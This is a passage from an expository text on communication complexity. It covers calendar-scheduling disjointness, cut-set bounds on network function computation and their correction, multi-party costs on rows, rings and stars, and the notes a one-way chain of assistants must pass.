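4. If one list becomes empty, there is no shared slot. If the lists stop shrinking as expected, the parties conclude that there is one.

This takes about log k rounds. Sağlam and Tardos choose smaller random sets, which take more bits to describe but remove more slots. This reduces the number of rounds to about log* k, which is at most five for any k that could arise in practice. If Alice may send only one message, the number of bits needed rises to order k log k, by an argument from the INDEX problem, which a later section covers.

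The leading constant is also known here, and Braverman gives it as 2/ln 2, or about 2.885 bits per free slot, when n is much larger than k. For k = 10 that is 29 bits instead of 78, but 10 is small for a formula that becomes exact only as k grows.

### Are typical calendars hard?

A worst-case bound does not limit an office whose calendars are unlike the hard inputs. On the coin-toss calendars, for example, checking a few slots was enough. Anyone who applies the bound to a real team has to explain why that team would encounter the hard inputs.

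Yao's principle partly answers this, because it turns every worst-case bound for randomised protocols into an average-case bound for some distribution. The form of that distribution matters. *Communication complexity of disjointness under product distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that order √(n log(1/ε)) bits are enough if the two calendars are independent and the parties know the distributions. Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck had established the √n growth in 2015.

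The proof starts by picking a moderate number of Alice's possible calendars at random and letting U be the set of slots that are free in at least one of them. Any calendar of Alice's whose free slots lie inside U is disjoint from any of Bob's whose free slots lie outside it. If independent calendars have a reasonable chance of being disjoint, some choice of U makes both groups fairly large. Once the parties learn that one person's calendar belongs to such a group, they can ignore at least half of the slots and continue with the rest.

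Some independent calendars do require on the order of √n bits. If two people are each free in about 32 random slots out of 1,000, they share one free slot on average, and about a third of the time they share none. Babai, Frankl and Simon showed that order √n bits are necessary in this case if the chance of error must be below one in a hundred.

The number of bits needed can rise from order √n to order n only if the calendars are correlated. Hunter and colleagues show that order √(n(k + 1)/ε) bits are enough when the calendars have k bits of mutual information, and Bottesch and colleagues had already found distributions that need that many for k between 1 and εn. In one hard distribution that Braverman describes, each slot is equally likely to suit only Alice, only Bob or neither, and half the time one random slot is then changed to suit both. Before that change, the calendars have about 0.25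 bits of mutual information per slot, or roughly 250 bits in total. Real calendars could well look like this. Two nurses who cover for each other are rarely off at the same time, and two colleagues who meet often may already have filled nearly all the slots they had in common.

Other questions are hard in the typical case even when the two calendars are uncorrelated. One example is whether the number of shared free slots is even or odd, with every slot in both calendars set by a fair coin toss. The discrepancy method measures how far any rectangle departs from an even split between the two answers. For this question the imbalance is at most 2^(−n/2) of the whole table, so the parties learn almost nothing about the answer from a transcript unless its rectangle is tiny. For random calendars of 1,000 slots and an error of one per cent, Braverman's version of the bound is 500 bits.

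Dividing up a task therefore requires knowing the question and the likely inputs as well as the size of the data. The table gives the number of bits that have to cross the cut when both sides must learn the answer, leaving out lower-order terms. Here ε is the permitted probability of error.

| Question about two n-slot calendars | Bits if always right | Bits if small errors are acceptable | For 1,000 slots |
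|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total number of free slots even? | 2 | 2 | 2 in both cases |
| Are the calendars identical? | n + 1 | log₂(1/ε) + 1, with shared coins | 1,001; or 21 for an error of about one in a million |
| Is any slot free for both? | n + 1 | about 0.4827n | 1,001; or about 483 |
| The same, with at most k free slots each | order k log(2n/k) | about 2.885k, for n much larger than k | for k = 10, at most 79; or about 29 |
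| The same, for independent calendars with known distributions | n + 1 in the worst case | at most order √(n log(1/ε)) on average over inputs | 1,001; the second bound has no stated constant |
| Is the number of shared free slots even? | n or n + 1 | at least about n/2 | 1,000 or 1,001; or at least 500 |
| Which slots are free for both? | between 1.585n and 2n | about 1.4923n | 1,585 to 2,000; or about 1,492 |

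## Is the narrowest cut always the true limit?

Each cut of a team gives a minimum number of steps for a task, and the work can't finish in fewer steps than the largest of these minimums. A well-organised team can always finish in that many steps if the task is to deliver data to one receiver. If the receiver instead wants an answer that depends on the data, the work may take longer, sometimes far longer.

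### Delivering data to one receiver

Suppose A wants to send its calendar to C in the four-worker graph, with its 100-bit lines inside the offices and its 8-bit (B to C) and 2-bit (A to D) lines between them. Four cuts put A and C on different sides:

| A's side | C's side | Capacity in bits a minute |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 100 + 2 = 102 |
| A, B | C, D | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| A, D | B, C | 100 + 100 = 200 |
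| A, B, D | C | 8 + 100 = 108 |

The narrowest cut limits A to 10 bits a minute. A can reach that rate by sending 8 bits a minute through B and 2 through D. Sending the 1,000-slot calendar then takes 101 minutes, because the first bits take a minute to reach B and D.

The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the highest steady rate at which one node can send data to another always equals the capacity of the narrowest cut between them. To see why, suppose A sends as much as it can, rerouting traffic until no change would get any more through to C. A then forms a group with every worker that one more bit from A could still reach, either over a line with spare room or by cancelling traffic that now flows the other way. C is outside this group, since otherwise A could send more, so the group is one side of a cut. Every line leading out of the group is full and no traffic flows back in, since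 otherwise the worker at the far end would also be in the group. The traffic reaching C therefore equals the capacity of that cut.

The narrowest cut is also the true limit when several workers have data for the same receiver. Suppose each of them has one bit to send, every line carries one bit per step, and |C| lines separate m of the senders from the receiver. Then the receiver can get at most |C|/m complete sets of data per step. *Network Coding for Computing* (Appuswamy, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2010) cites a proof that the smallest of these ratios is always achievable, and that the workers in between only need to forward what they receive. This result depends on having a single receiver. When many separate pairs of workers use the same network, the best rate can fall below a standard cut bound by a factor that grows like the logarithm of the number of pairs.

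### From data to answers

A receiver who wants only an answer often needs much less than all the data. Appuswamy and colleagues study this in networks of one-way lines that form no loops. (A team whose members talk back and forth fits this model if each worker at each time step counts as a separate node, as in the graphs of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues.) Some workers, the sources, hold the inputs, and one receiver must compute a function f of them without error. The team may handle questions in batches, and if it answers k questions using each line n times, its rate is k/n. The computing capacity is the highest rate the team can reach or approach with batches of any size.

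Take a cut, and consider the sources whose every route to the receiver passes through it. Two settings of their inputs are equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the answer, whatever the other sources hold. The footprint size R of the cut is the number of groups of equivalent settings. If a cut separates seven yes-or-no votes from the receiver, R depends on what the receiver wants to know:

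- The full list of votes has 2^7 = 128 groups, or 7 bits.
- The number of yes votes has 8 groups, or 3 bits.
- Whether that number is even has 2 groups, or 1 bit, and so does whether anyone voted yes.

For the calendar question, no two of Alice's calendars are equivalent, because for any two, some calendar of Bob's overlaps with one and not the other, so the footprint size is 2^1000.

The bound that Appuswamy and colleagues propose is

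computing capacity ≤ min |C| / log₂ R,

where the minimum runs over all cuts and |C| is the number of one-bit lines in the cut. Their argument is a count of messages. A batch of k questions has R^k combinations of groups. If the lines of the cut carried the same bits for two different combinations, the receiver would sometimes give the same answer where the right answers differ. In n uses the lines can carry 2^(n|C|) different messages, so n|C| must be at least k log₂ R. If seven votes lie behind a single one-bit line, for example, the receiver can learn at most one total every three steps.

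This bound is exact for every function if the network is a tree in which each worker sends everything to just one other worker. Each worker reports only which group the inputs behind it belong to, and the next worker combines these reports with its own input to find the group it must report. Sending reports in batches avoids wasting bits when the number of groups is not a power of 2. For example, a worker with 100 reports, each of which can take three values, needs 159 bits to send them as a batch, but 200 bits to send them separately. The narrowest cut is therefore the true limit for a hierarchy in which everyone reports to one superior and nobody sends anything back down.

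The bound is also exact on any network if the receiver wants a single weighted sum in arithmetic modulo a prime, such as the parity of all the inputs. For other functions and networks, the team can still divide its time among several trees that each link all the sources to the receiver. This guarantees a rate that may be well below the bound.

### A mistake in the bound

Appuswamy and colleagues stated their bound for every network, but Huang, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Comments on Cut-Set Bounds on Network Function Computation*, found a small network that exceeds it. Workers 1, 2 and 3 each hold one bit. Each worker has a one-bit line to a relay and another to the receiver, and the relay has a one-bit line to the receiver. The receiver must compute x₁x₂ + x₃ modulo 2, which is worker 3's bit, flipped if the other two bits are both 1.

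The team can answer two questions while using each line only once, so the rate is 2. For one question, the workers send their bits to the relay, which works out the answer and sends it to the receiver. For the other, they send their bits directly to the receiver.

Removing the three lines that reach the receiver from worker 1, worker 3 and the relay cuts off workers 1 and 3, whose two bits have four possible settings. For any two of these settings, some value of x₂ leads to different answers, so R is 4. The formula then gives a maximum rate of 3/2, but the team achieves a rate of 2.

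The error is the claim that the cut must always carry different messages for inputs in different groups. The relay also receives a message from worker 2. If x₂ is 0, only x₃ matters, and if x₂ is 1, only x₁ + x₃ matters, so for either value the lines of the cut need to distinguish only two cases instead of four. In two-party terms, Alice is workers 1 and 3 and the relay, and Bob is worker 2 and the receiver. The footprint size measures what Alice must send in one-way communication. But the line from worker 2 to the relay runs back across the cut, so Bob can send a message first, and then a single bit from Alice is enough. The simulation argument avoids this mistake because it counts communication in both directions.

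To repair the bound, Huang, Tan and colleagues fix the inputs of any outside sources that feed into the cut. Given those values, two settings of the cut-off inputs are equivalent if swapping them never changes the answer, whatever the remaining sources hold. Let W be the largest number of groups that any choice of fixed values produces. The corrected bound is

computing capacity ≤ min |C| / log₂ W.

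Since W is never larger than R, the corrected bound is never stricter than the original. In the example, W is 2 for the three-line cut, which now allows a rate of 3. The strictest cut consists of the lines to the receiver from worker 3 and the relay. It gives 2/log₂ 2 = 2, which is the true rate.

The correction changes nothing for trees, where no outside source feeds into the cuts that matter. It also changes nothing when the task is to deliver all the data, or to compute a weighted sum modulo a prime or an ordinary total. Huang, Tan and colleagues found the same mistake in a paper by Kowshik and Kumar and confirmed that several later results based on the original bound were still correct.

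### Three votes and two clerks

The corrected bound is valid, but it can be loose. Suppose three people each vote yes or no. A left clerk sees votes 1 and 2, and a right clerk sees votes 2 and 3. Each clerk can send a teller one bit per step, and the teller must find out how many people voted yes. There are four possible totals, and the clerks can together send four different pairs of bits per step, so the corrected bound allows the teller to learn one total per step.

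Guang, Yeung and colleagues (2017) explain in *Improved Upper Bound on the Network Function Computing Capacity* why the clerks can't send one total per step. They would have to use exactly one pair of bits for each total. The teller would then see the same pair whether only person 1 or only person 3 voted yes, so the left clerk would have to send the same bit for "yes, no" as for "no, no". But then, if person 2 votes no and person 3 votes yes, the teller can't tell whether person 1 voted yes, and so whether the total is 2 or 1.

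The teller must therefore receive more different messages than there are answers. Totals of 0 and 3 need at least one pair of reports each, and totals of 1 and 2 need at least two each, for a total of at least six. For k elections the clerks need at least 6^k combinations of messages, but in n steps they can send only 4^n, so the rate k/n is at most 2/log₂ 6, or about 0.77.

Appuswamy and colleagues had already shown that the clerks can achieve this rate. For half of the elections, the left clerk adds vote 2 to vote 1 and reports 0, 1 or 2, while the right clerk reports only vote 3. For the other half, they swap roles. A batch of 100 elections takes 130 steps, although every cut is wide enough to finish in 100. Dividing time among trees guarantees a rate of only 1/2, so this guarantee and the corrected bound are both far from the true rate here.

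A different question about the same votes gives an even plainer case. Suppose the teller wants to know how person 2 voted, and whether persons 1 and 3 voted the same way. This answer has two bits, and there are two lines, so the corrected bound is again 1. Guang, Yeung and colleagues prove that the true capacity is 2/3, which the clerks can reach by simply forwarding all three votes. No cleverer scheme improves on that. (The earlier result about weighted sums does not apply, because the teller wants two of them.)

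In both cases the cut bound treats the two lines as one line that carries two bits per step. But the lines begin at different clerks, and neither clerk sees enough to work out the answer. A worker who saw all three votes and controlled both lines could send one answer per step.

### The gap has no limit

Appuswamy and colleagues also built networks where the bound exceeds the true rate by as large a factor as one likes. In these, M workers hold one bit each, and the receiver wants the total. Each worker has one line to the receiver and L lines to a relay, which has L lines of its own to the receiver. To cut off m of the workers, one must cut their m direct lines and at least L lines to or from the relay. The bound is therefore the smallest value of

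(L + m) / log₂(m + 1).

This is about 5.7 for L = 10 (at m = 7) and about 26 for L = 100. The workers can reach a rate of 1 by sending their bits directly to the receiver. As M grows while L stays fixed, the true capacity falls towards 1.

To prove this, suppose the team could answer k questions in n steps, with k larger than n. Each worker then holds k bits but can send only n bits over the direct line, so some message on that line must stand for at least 2^(k−n) different strings. If every worker's string is one of these, the receiver has only the nL bits from the relay to tell them apart. But the receiver may need to distinguish at least (M + 1)^(γk) lists of totals, where γ is a positive number that depends only on k/n. With enough workers, this exceeds the 2^(nL) messages the relay can send.

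If L also grows, but slowly enough, the bound rises without limit while the true rate stays near 1. The correction to the bound does not help, since it leaves totals unchanged. However, the proof requires a very large number of workers, M. With L = 10, its inequality rules out a rate of 2 only when M is above roughly 2^120. The theorem shows that no general guarantee is possible, but it does not show how large the gap is for a team of a hundred.

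Someone planning a team can show that a budget of bits or steps is too small by finding one narrow cut. To show that a budget is large enough, the planner has to describe what each worker will send, as the tree scheme does, because checking wide cuts can't show this, however many there are.

### Sharper bounds

Guang, Yeung and colleagues turned the count of six into a general method. They divide the lines of a cut into parts, each of which cuts off at least one source by itself. Then they fix the inputs of any sources that only the whole cut separates from the receiver, such as vote 2, and count the combinations of reports that the parts must be able to send. This gives the exact capacity for both questions about the votes. *Linear network codes for vector-linear network function computation over three-layer networks* (Xu and Ge, 2026) states the condition on the parts more strictly than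 the 2017 preprint did, requiring that a source cut off by one part not feed into any other part. The count requires this because it treats the messages on different parts as independent.

Even this bound is not always exact. Guang, Yeung and colleagues found a small network with two sources where no scheme reaches the bound when the receiver must compute the larger of two bits. They could not rule out schemes that come arbitrarily close. Guang and Zhang (2023) then showed with another example, in *Zero-Error Distributed Function Compression for Binary Arithmetic Sum*, that the bound is not tight in general.

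These bounds also assume that messages have a fixed length, so they concern the worst case. Guang, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Uniquely-Decodable Coding for Zero-Error Network Function Computation*, let workers use short messages for common inputs and long ones for rare inputs, and measure the average number of bits on the busiest line. Suppose one clerk sees three votes, each a fair coin toss, and reports the total. Fixed-length messages take 2 bits per election, but variable-length messages reduce the average to about 1.81 bits over a long series, without errors. Guang, Yang and Zhang prove a lower bound on this average for every network and function. A planner whose budget limits the average number of bits should use a bound of this kind, because the worst-case bound could wrongly rule out a workable plan.

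No general formula exists for the computing capacity, even for fairly simple questions. When the receiver wants several weighted sums at once, *Distributed Source Coding for Compressing Vector-Linear Functions* (2025) reports a complete solution for only one small type of network, the diamond.

Xu and Ge study this problem in networks with a single layer of workers between the sources and the receiver. Each worker sees some of the inputs and can send only sums of those. The receiver must combine the sums it gets into the ones it wants. Sometimes the best plan includes sums that the receiver needs only for computing others. In the example of the two clerks, neither can work out whether votes 1 and 3 agree, so they have to send the two votes separately. Xu and Ge show exactly how much each worker must send to supply the receiver with a given set of sums, but choosing the best set remains difficult.

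They solve this for some cases in which the inputs form a ring, each worker has a run of neighbouring inputs, and the weights in the sums to be computed have no special relationships that make the task easier. If each worker has enough of the ring, their schemes reach the exact capacity. If each worker has less, the schemes reach the cut-set bound rounded down to a whole number. If the bound were 2.5 answers per step, for example, the true capacity would be between 2 and 2.5.

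## How much must be sent in total when many workers hold parts of the input?

Suppose 16 workers sit in a row, each with a calendar of 1,000 slots, and each can exchange messages only with their neighbours. The cut in the middle limits what workers 8 and 9 can pass between them, but information from one end must travel over 15 lines to reach the other. We measure total communication by adding up the bits sent on every line, so a bit that travels over five lines counts five times.

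Each line in the row is a cut by itself, but the numbers of bits the cuts require can't simply be added, because communication complexity concerns the worst input, and the worst input for one cut may be an easy one for another. Prasoon Tiwari, who studied rows, rings and grids of processors in 1987, made a conjecture about the simplest case, in which only the two end workers hold inputs and nobody uses randomness. He conjectured that the minimum total is always the number of lines times the two-party communication complexity, so that the workers in between can do no better than pass messages along. As *Topology Matters in Communication* (Chattopadhyay, Radhakrishnan and Rudra, 2014) describes, Kushilevitz, Linial and Ostrovsky later found a function for which the total can be about a quarter smaller, and Dietzfelbinger proved that it never falls below about 0.275 times Tiwari's figure.

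### One distribution for every cut

The remedy is to work with averages. Choose one probability distribution for all the inputs together, and for each cut find how many bits must cross it on average. Averages add up, even when the traffic on one line depends on the traffic on another. (The team must still have a small chance of error on every input, including inputs that never arise under the chosen distribution.)

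In most graphs a line belongs to many cuts, and simple addition would count its bits several times. Chattopadhyay and Rudra (2018), in *The Range of Topological Effects on Communication*, handle the overlaps with a linear program, which minimises a sum subject to linear constraints. It has one variable x_e for each line e and one constraint for each cut C:

minimise Σ x_e over all lines,

subject to Σ x_e over the lines that cross C ≥ b(C) for every cut C, and x_e ≥ 0.

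Here x_e is the average number of bits sent on line e, and b(C) is the average number that two parties would need to exchange if one held all the inputs on one side of C and the other held the rest. By the simulation argument, the traffic of any team that solves the problem satisfies every constraint, so the team's total traffic is at least the minimum of the program.

Suppose each calendar entry is a fair coin toss, and one worker must find out, for every slot, whether the number of free people is odd or even. This is the bitwise XOR of the calendars. The workers on each side of a cut can combine their calendars into one n-bit string, but the side that gives the answer needs the other side's whole string, so b(C) is n. For the row, the minimum is 15n, or 15,000 bits. The workers can achieve this if each one XORs the string they receive with their own calendar and sends the result to the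 next worker.

Now add a line between workers 1 and 16 to make a ring. Every cut then has at least two lines, so n/2 bits on each of the 16 lines satisfy all the constraints, and the linear program's minimum falls to 8n. Computing the answer without errors still takes 15n bits, because each of the 15 workers who don't give the answer must send at least n bits, and every bit has only one sender. The linear program's minimum is lower because its constraints count the bits on each line without regard to direction. But if every cut that separates the inputs requires n bits, that minimum is still at least n/2 times the number of lines in a Steiner tree, the smallest tree that connects all the workers who hold inputs.

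### Combining on the way or meeting in the middle

Chattopadhyay and Rudra distinguish two patterns. In one, each worker combines the message it receives with its own input and passes on a message of the same length. The total communication is then proportional to the number of lines in the Steiner tree, which is 15 for the row. XOR and equality (whether all 16 calendars are identical) both follow this pattern. To test equality with the same 20 random parities as for two calendars, each worker sends 20 bits, plus one bit to report any mismatch so far. This takes 15 × 21 = 315 bits, however long the calendars are. Every yes-or-no question whose answer depends on all the inputs needs at least on the order of one bit per line of the tree, since some information must cross each cut.

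Element distinctness asks whether all the inputs differ from one another. A worker in the middle can't merge two different hashes (short random summaries, such as the parities), because either one may match a calendar further along. Instead, every worker can send a hash to a median, a worker whose total distance from the others is as small as possible. Worker 8 is a median of the row, with seven workers on one side and eight on the other, so the hashes cross 28 + 36 = 64 edges in total. With 120 pairs of workers, 27-bit hashes keep the chance of a false match below one in a million, and the total communication is 64 × 27 = 1,728 bits. The gap between merging hashes along the tree and sending them all to a median widens as the row grows. For 100 workers, the tree has 99 edges, but the distances to the median add up to 2,500.

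To see whether the trip to the centre is necessary, consider a cut with a workers on one side and b on the other. The two sides must solve a disjointness problem between a set of a calendars and a set of b calendars. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that this takes order min(a, b) bits on average when the calendars are random but all different. Along the row, min(a, b) rises from 1 to 8 and falls back to 1, so its sum over the cuts is again 64.

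For other graphs they use a theorem of Bourgain's about distances. It supplies a collection of cuts in which at least d cuts separate any two workers at distance d, while each line belongs to at most β cuts, where β is of order log k for k workers. Adding up the cuts and dividing by β gives, up to a constant factor,

total ≥ (1/β) Σ min(a, b) ≥ (1/βk) Σ ab ≥ (1/βk) Σ d(u, v) ≥ σ/(2β).

The first two sums run over the cuts, and the third runs over all pairs of workers u and v, where d(u, v) is the distance between them. The second step holds because neither a nor b exceeds k, and the third step holds because a cut separates ab pairs. In the last step, σ is the median worker's total distance from the others, and no worker has a smaller total. The plan with hashes is therefore within logarithmic factors of the best. If the team may toss coins but must never err, the total number of bits sent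 rises by about n times the greatest distance between two workers, or 15,000 bits for the row.

Some questions require about as much communication as sending every full calendar to the centre. For example, the team may want to know whether any of eight pairs of workers (1 and 9, 2 and 10, and so on) has a free slot in common. Partners sit eight lines apart, so sending one calendar from each pair to the other partner takes 8 × 8 × 1,000 = 64,000 bits. By the two-party bound, at least about 483 bits must cross each cut for every pair it separates, which adds up to about 31,000 bits over all the cuts. Similar bounds hold in other graphs, up to a factor of log k. They also apply when each worker knows some of the acquaintances among a group of people and the team wants to know whether any three people all know one another.

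Larger teams may work in two stages. Suppose the workers form groups, each group's result is the bitwise XOR of its calendars, and the team wants to know whether these results all differ. If every group computes its full XOR first, each line of its tree carries n bits. But the parity of an XOR is the XOR of the parities, so the groups can first hash their calendars using parities and then combine only the hashes, which takes on the order of log k bits per line. Chattopadhyay and Rudra prove that this plan is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. It works only because the groups know in advance what the team will compute from their results in the second stage.

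### When a slot must suit everyone

With k workers, each has a calendar and one link to a coordinator, who has no calendar. Deciding whether any slot suits all k workers is the multi-party set disjointness problem. Sending every calendar to the coordinator takes nk bits.

*Lower Bounds for Number-in-Hand Multiparty Communication Complexity, Made Easy* (Phillips, Verbin and Zhang, 2011) introduced a simple way to derive a bound for such a star from a two-party bound. The inputs come from a distribution that treats all workers alike. Alice plays a worker picked at random, and Bob plays everyone else, including the coordinator. A random worker's line carries 1/k of the traffic on average, so if Alice and Bob need L bits, the team needs kL. For bitwise XOR, L is n, so the bound is of order nk. The method also gives a bound of order nk for listing all the slots that suit everyone, provided that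 there are thousands of times as many slots as workers. But it seems to fail for deciding only whether such a slot exists.

To see why, take 100 workers and 1,000 slots. Alice's entry for a slot matters only if the other 99 people are all free then. So a slot with exactly one busy person matters only on that person's line, and a slot with two or more matters on none. Slots that suit everyone matter on every line, but if there are many of them, one is easy to find. An average worker therefore has about ten slots that matter. Bob, who sees the other 99 calendars, can list those ten in about 81 bits. Phillips and colleagues estimate that order (n log k)/k bits per line are enough for any symmetric distribution. Adding up the lines gives at most about 8,100 bits here, far below the 100,000 bits the obvious plan sends.

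For any single line, some inputs force it to carry many bits. If workers 1 and 2 have a hard pair of calendars and the other 98 people are always free, the line to worker 1 must carry hundreds of bits. But the other 98 lines need to carry almost nothing on those inputs, and the bits required on different inputs can't be added together to bound the total. Chattopadhyay and Rudra knew of no single input distribution that makes the two-party problems hard enough across all the cuts.

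The two-party game is too easy because Bob starts with 99 calendars, while a real coordinator starts with none. Braverman, Ellen and colleagues (2013) account for this in *A Tight Bound for Set Disjointness in the Message-Passing Model* and prove a bound of order nk. In their hard inputs, an average of two slots out of three are filled by having each person toss a coin to decide whether they are free. In the rest, exactly one person, chosen at random, is busy. The coordinator can recognise a coin-toss slot by asking a few people, since at least one of them will probably be busy. In the other slots, the coordinator has to find the one busy person among 100 to be sure that the slot doesn't suit everyone.

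The coordinator has two obvious plans, and both require order nk bits of communication. It can collect all the calendars, but most of what it receives concerns coin-toss slots that don't matter. Or it can tell everyone which slots have a single busy person, and only that person replies. The replies are short, but a worker who is free in a slot usually can't tell which kind it is, so the list gives each of the k workers order n bits of new information.

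Braverman and colleagues cover every other plan by adding what the coordinator learns to what each worker learns from the coordinator. This sum is at most twice the number of bits sent. Both parts are needed. When everyone sends in their calendar, the workers learn nothing. When the coordinator instead asks the workers about each slot in turn until someone is busy, it learns only order n log k bits.

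As in the two-party proof, each slot contributes separately to the sum, so it remains to show that a single slot contributes order k. The team must distinguish the case where everyone is free from the case where only worker i is busy. By an argument like the one for two-party transcripts, it must also distinguish "only i is busy" from "only j is busy". The case where both are busy differs from each of these by one worker's entry, so at least one of the two changes must noticeably affect the transcript, and it can do so only through that worker's own line. Averaging over all pairs shows that a typical line carries at least a fixed amount of information about each slot.

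The proof requires k to be at least of order log n, so that a slot set by coin tosses almost never suits every worker. Its constant is only about 1/100, so for 100 workers and 1,000 slots the lower bound is roughly a thousand bits at most. The result shows how total communication grows, but is little help in estimating how many bits a particular case needs.

This bound depends on the lines being private. If the workers instead wrote on a board that everyone could read, each in turn could cross off only their busy slots that nobody had crossed off yet, which would take order n log k bits. For bitwise XOR, Phillips and colleagues prove a lower bound of order nk bits even with a board.

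### From the star to any graph

Chattopadhyay and Rudra extend the star bound to every graph. If the Steiner tree has ST lines, disjointness needs at least order n · ST/(log k)² bits. The workers can solve it with n · ST bits if each one passes along the tree a list of the slots that suit everyone so far.

The proof grows a ball around each worker who holds a calendar. All the balls grow at the same speed and merge when they meet. At any moment, the balls act as the workers in a star and the rest of the graph acts as the coordinator, so the star bound applies to the lines at the boundaries of the balls. As the balls grow, they reach new lines, and the sum of these bounds is close to n times the size of the tree. Merging changes the star, so the proof averages over order log k hard distributions, which weakens the final bound by a factor of log k. Using the star bound weakens it by another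 factor of log k.

For 16 workers, (log k)² is 16, which would cancel the row's factor of 15, but the row has a simpler proof that avoids this loss. If the two end workers hold a hard pair of calendars and everyone else is always free, all 15 cuts separate the hard pair. Each cut must then carry about 483 bits, for a total of about 7,200. A single distribution is enough because the row has no branches.

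The table compares the questions for the row of 16 workers with 1,000 slots each. It allows small errors except for XOR, and it leaves out lower-order terms.

| Question | Cost grows like | Bits in a simple plan | Bits required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the calendars identical? | tree | 315 | order 15 |
| Is the number of free people even, for each slot? | n × tree | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Does any slot suit everyone? | n × tree | 15,000 | about 7,200 |
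| Are all the calendars different? | distances to the centre | 1,728 | order 64 |
| Does any of the eight pairs share a free slot? | n × distances to the centre | 64,000 | about 31,000 |

### When time is the limit

The plan that sends the fewest bits may be slow. *Tight Network Topology Dependent Bounds on Rounds of Communication* (Chattopadhyay, Langberg and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one worker has n bits to send to another. Suppose n is 10,000, and the workers are connected by a direct line and by 100 separate routes of 100 lines each. Every line carries one bit per step. Sending the message over the direct line takes 10,000 steps and 10,000 bits in total. Splitting it evenly among the long routes takes only 199 steps, but a million bits in total, because each bit crosses 100 lines.

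A team can solve disjointness faster by using several Steiner trees at once. With m trees that share no lines, each tree handles n/m of the slots, and the work takes about n/m steps plus the length of the longest route within a tree. Allowing longer routes may make room for more trees, and the best tradeoff gives the shortest possible time, up to logarithmic factors. If the calendars are long compared with the size of the graph, this time is about n divided by the number of lines in the narrowest cut between workers who hold calendars. The bound from the narrowest cut is therefore close to the true time here, unlike in the networks that count votes.

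Suppose 16 workers all have lines to one another. Sending every calendar to one worker takes 1,000 steps. If each worker instead collects the entries for a different sixteenth of the slots, it takes 63 steps. Both plans use 15,000 bits to collect the entries.

For element distinctness, sending every hash to the median worker causes congestion. In a 16-by-16 grid of 256 workers, that worker has only four lines, so one of them must carry at least 64 hashes. It is faster to spread the comparisons over all the workers, so that about the same amount of traffic flows between every pair, and this plan is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

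Time bounds also avoid the need for one distribution that is hard everywhere. If the team always finishes in T steps, no line carries more than T bits in either direction on any input, so a proof can use different worst-case inputs for each part of the graph. Chattopadhyay, Langberg and colleagues use this to prove bounds for teams with and without randomness. They also prove a counterpart to Tiwari's conjecture for time. When only two workers hold inputs, in any graph, the others can do better than pass messages along, but only by a limited amount. If the two would need S steps over a single direct line, the team needs at least a quarter of the time it would take to route S bits between them through the graph.

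## What can a one-way chain of assistants not pass on?

Suppose ten assistants read a long file in shifts. Each reads one part, combines it with the previous assistant's note, and passes a note of at most B bits to the next. The last assistant gives the answer. A cut between two neighbours separates what the chain has read from what it hasn't, and only one note crosses it. No assistant can question an earlier one, so the chain can't achieve the large savings that conversation can bring, as in the puzzle about the party guests.

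The same limits apply to a single reader with a small memory, because its memory serves as the note, as it did for the machine moving along a tape. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) uses this argument for algorithms that read a long list of constraints once.

### Residual functions

Let x be the part of the file before a cut, y the part after it, and f(x, y) the right answer. Fixing x leaves a function of y alone, f_x(y) = f(x, y), called the residual function of x. Different values of x can leave the same residual function. If R distinct residual functions are possible at a cut, a chain that never errs needs a note there with at least R possible values, which takes at least log₂ R bits, rounded up.

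R is the footprint size from the bound for networks, and the same counting argument proves the rule. If two different residual functions led to the same note, the later assistants would sometimes give the same answer where the right answers differ. The mistake in the network bound doesn't arise here, because it involved a line running back across the cut and a one-way chain has no such line.

Notes of this length are also enough for all the cuts together. The assistants number the residual functions beforehand, and each note gives the number of the current one. When the next assistant reads a part u, it fills u into the old residual function to get the new one, which it can do without knowing x. At the end of the file nothing remains to fill in, so the residual function is the answer. B only has to be as large as the longest of these notes.

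Suppose the file is a list of whole numbers and the chain must report the last three digits of their total. Only the last three digits of the total so far affect the answer, so there are 1,000 residual functions. A 10-bit note is enough at every cut, however much the chain has read.

Now suppose the file contains 500 invoice numbers from 000 to 999, and the chain must report whether any number appears twice. If the first t numbers are all different, each possible set of them leaves a different residual function. This is because, for any two such sets, one contains a number that the other lacks. If that number appears later and the other later numbers are all new, only the file that began with the set containing it has a duplicate. The note must therefore identify the whole set or record that a duplicate has already appeared, which takes 78 bits after 10 invoices, 465 after 100 and 995 after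 499.

The size of the note that assistants must pass on can depend as much on the order of the file as on the question. Suppose the question is whether two people share a free slot in their 1,000-slot calendars. If the chain reads all of one calendar before the other, each possible first calendar has a different residual function, so the note passed between the two calendars needs 1,000 bits. If each assistant instead reads both people's entries for the same weeks, one bit is enough at every cut, because it only has to record whether a shared free slot has been found.

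### A table and an unknown question

In the INDEX problem, Alice holds a table of K bits, Bob holds a position in it, and Bob wants the entry at that position. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, use a version in which one agent holds a manual of yes-or-no service decisions and another knows an error code. (A later section covers their tests of language models.)

Suppose Alice sends the only message. Any two different tables differ in at least one position, and Bob may hold that position, so all 2^K tables have different residual functions. If no error is allowed, a table of 1,024 bits therefore needs a message of 1,024 bits. If Bob speaks first, he can send his position in 10 bits and Alice can reply with one bit, for a total of 11.

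A chain gets the same benefit if the question comes at the front of the file. Suppose the first assistant reads the question and 16 others read 64 entries each. Each note has to give either the position to look for or, once an assistant has reached it, the entry found there. This takes 10 bits at every cut. If the question comes at the end, the last note needs 1,024 bits.

Allowing errors shortens Alice's message less than one might expect. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives a short proof from lecture notes by David Woodruff. Suppose Bob may be wrong with probability at most δ, whichever position he holds. Let the entries X₁, …, X_K be fair coin tosses, and let M be Alice's message.

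1. Bob can guess any entry X_i from M with an error of at most δ. Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain a quantity can be when someone can usually guess it, then gives H(X_i | M) ≤ h₂(δ).
2. The uncertainty about the whole table X is at most the sum of the uncertainties about its entries, so H(X | M) ≤ h₂(δ)K.
3. The table has K bits of entropy to begin with, so I(X; M) = K − H(X | M) ≥ (1 − h₂(δ))K.
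4. A message can't carry more information than its length in bits, so Alice must send at least (1 − h₂(δ))K bits.

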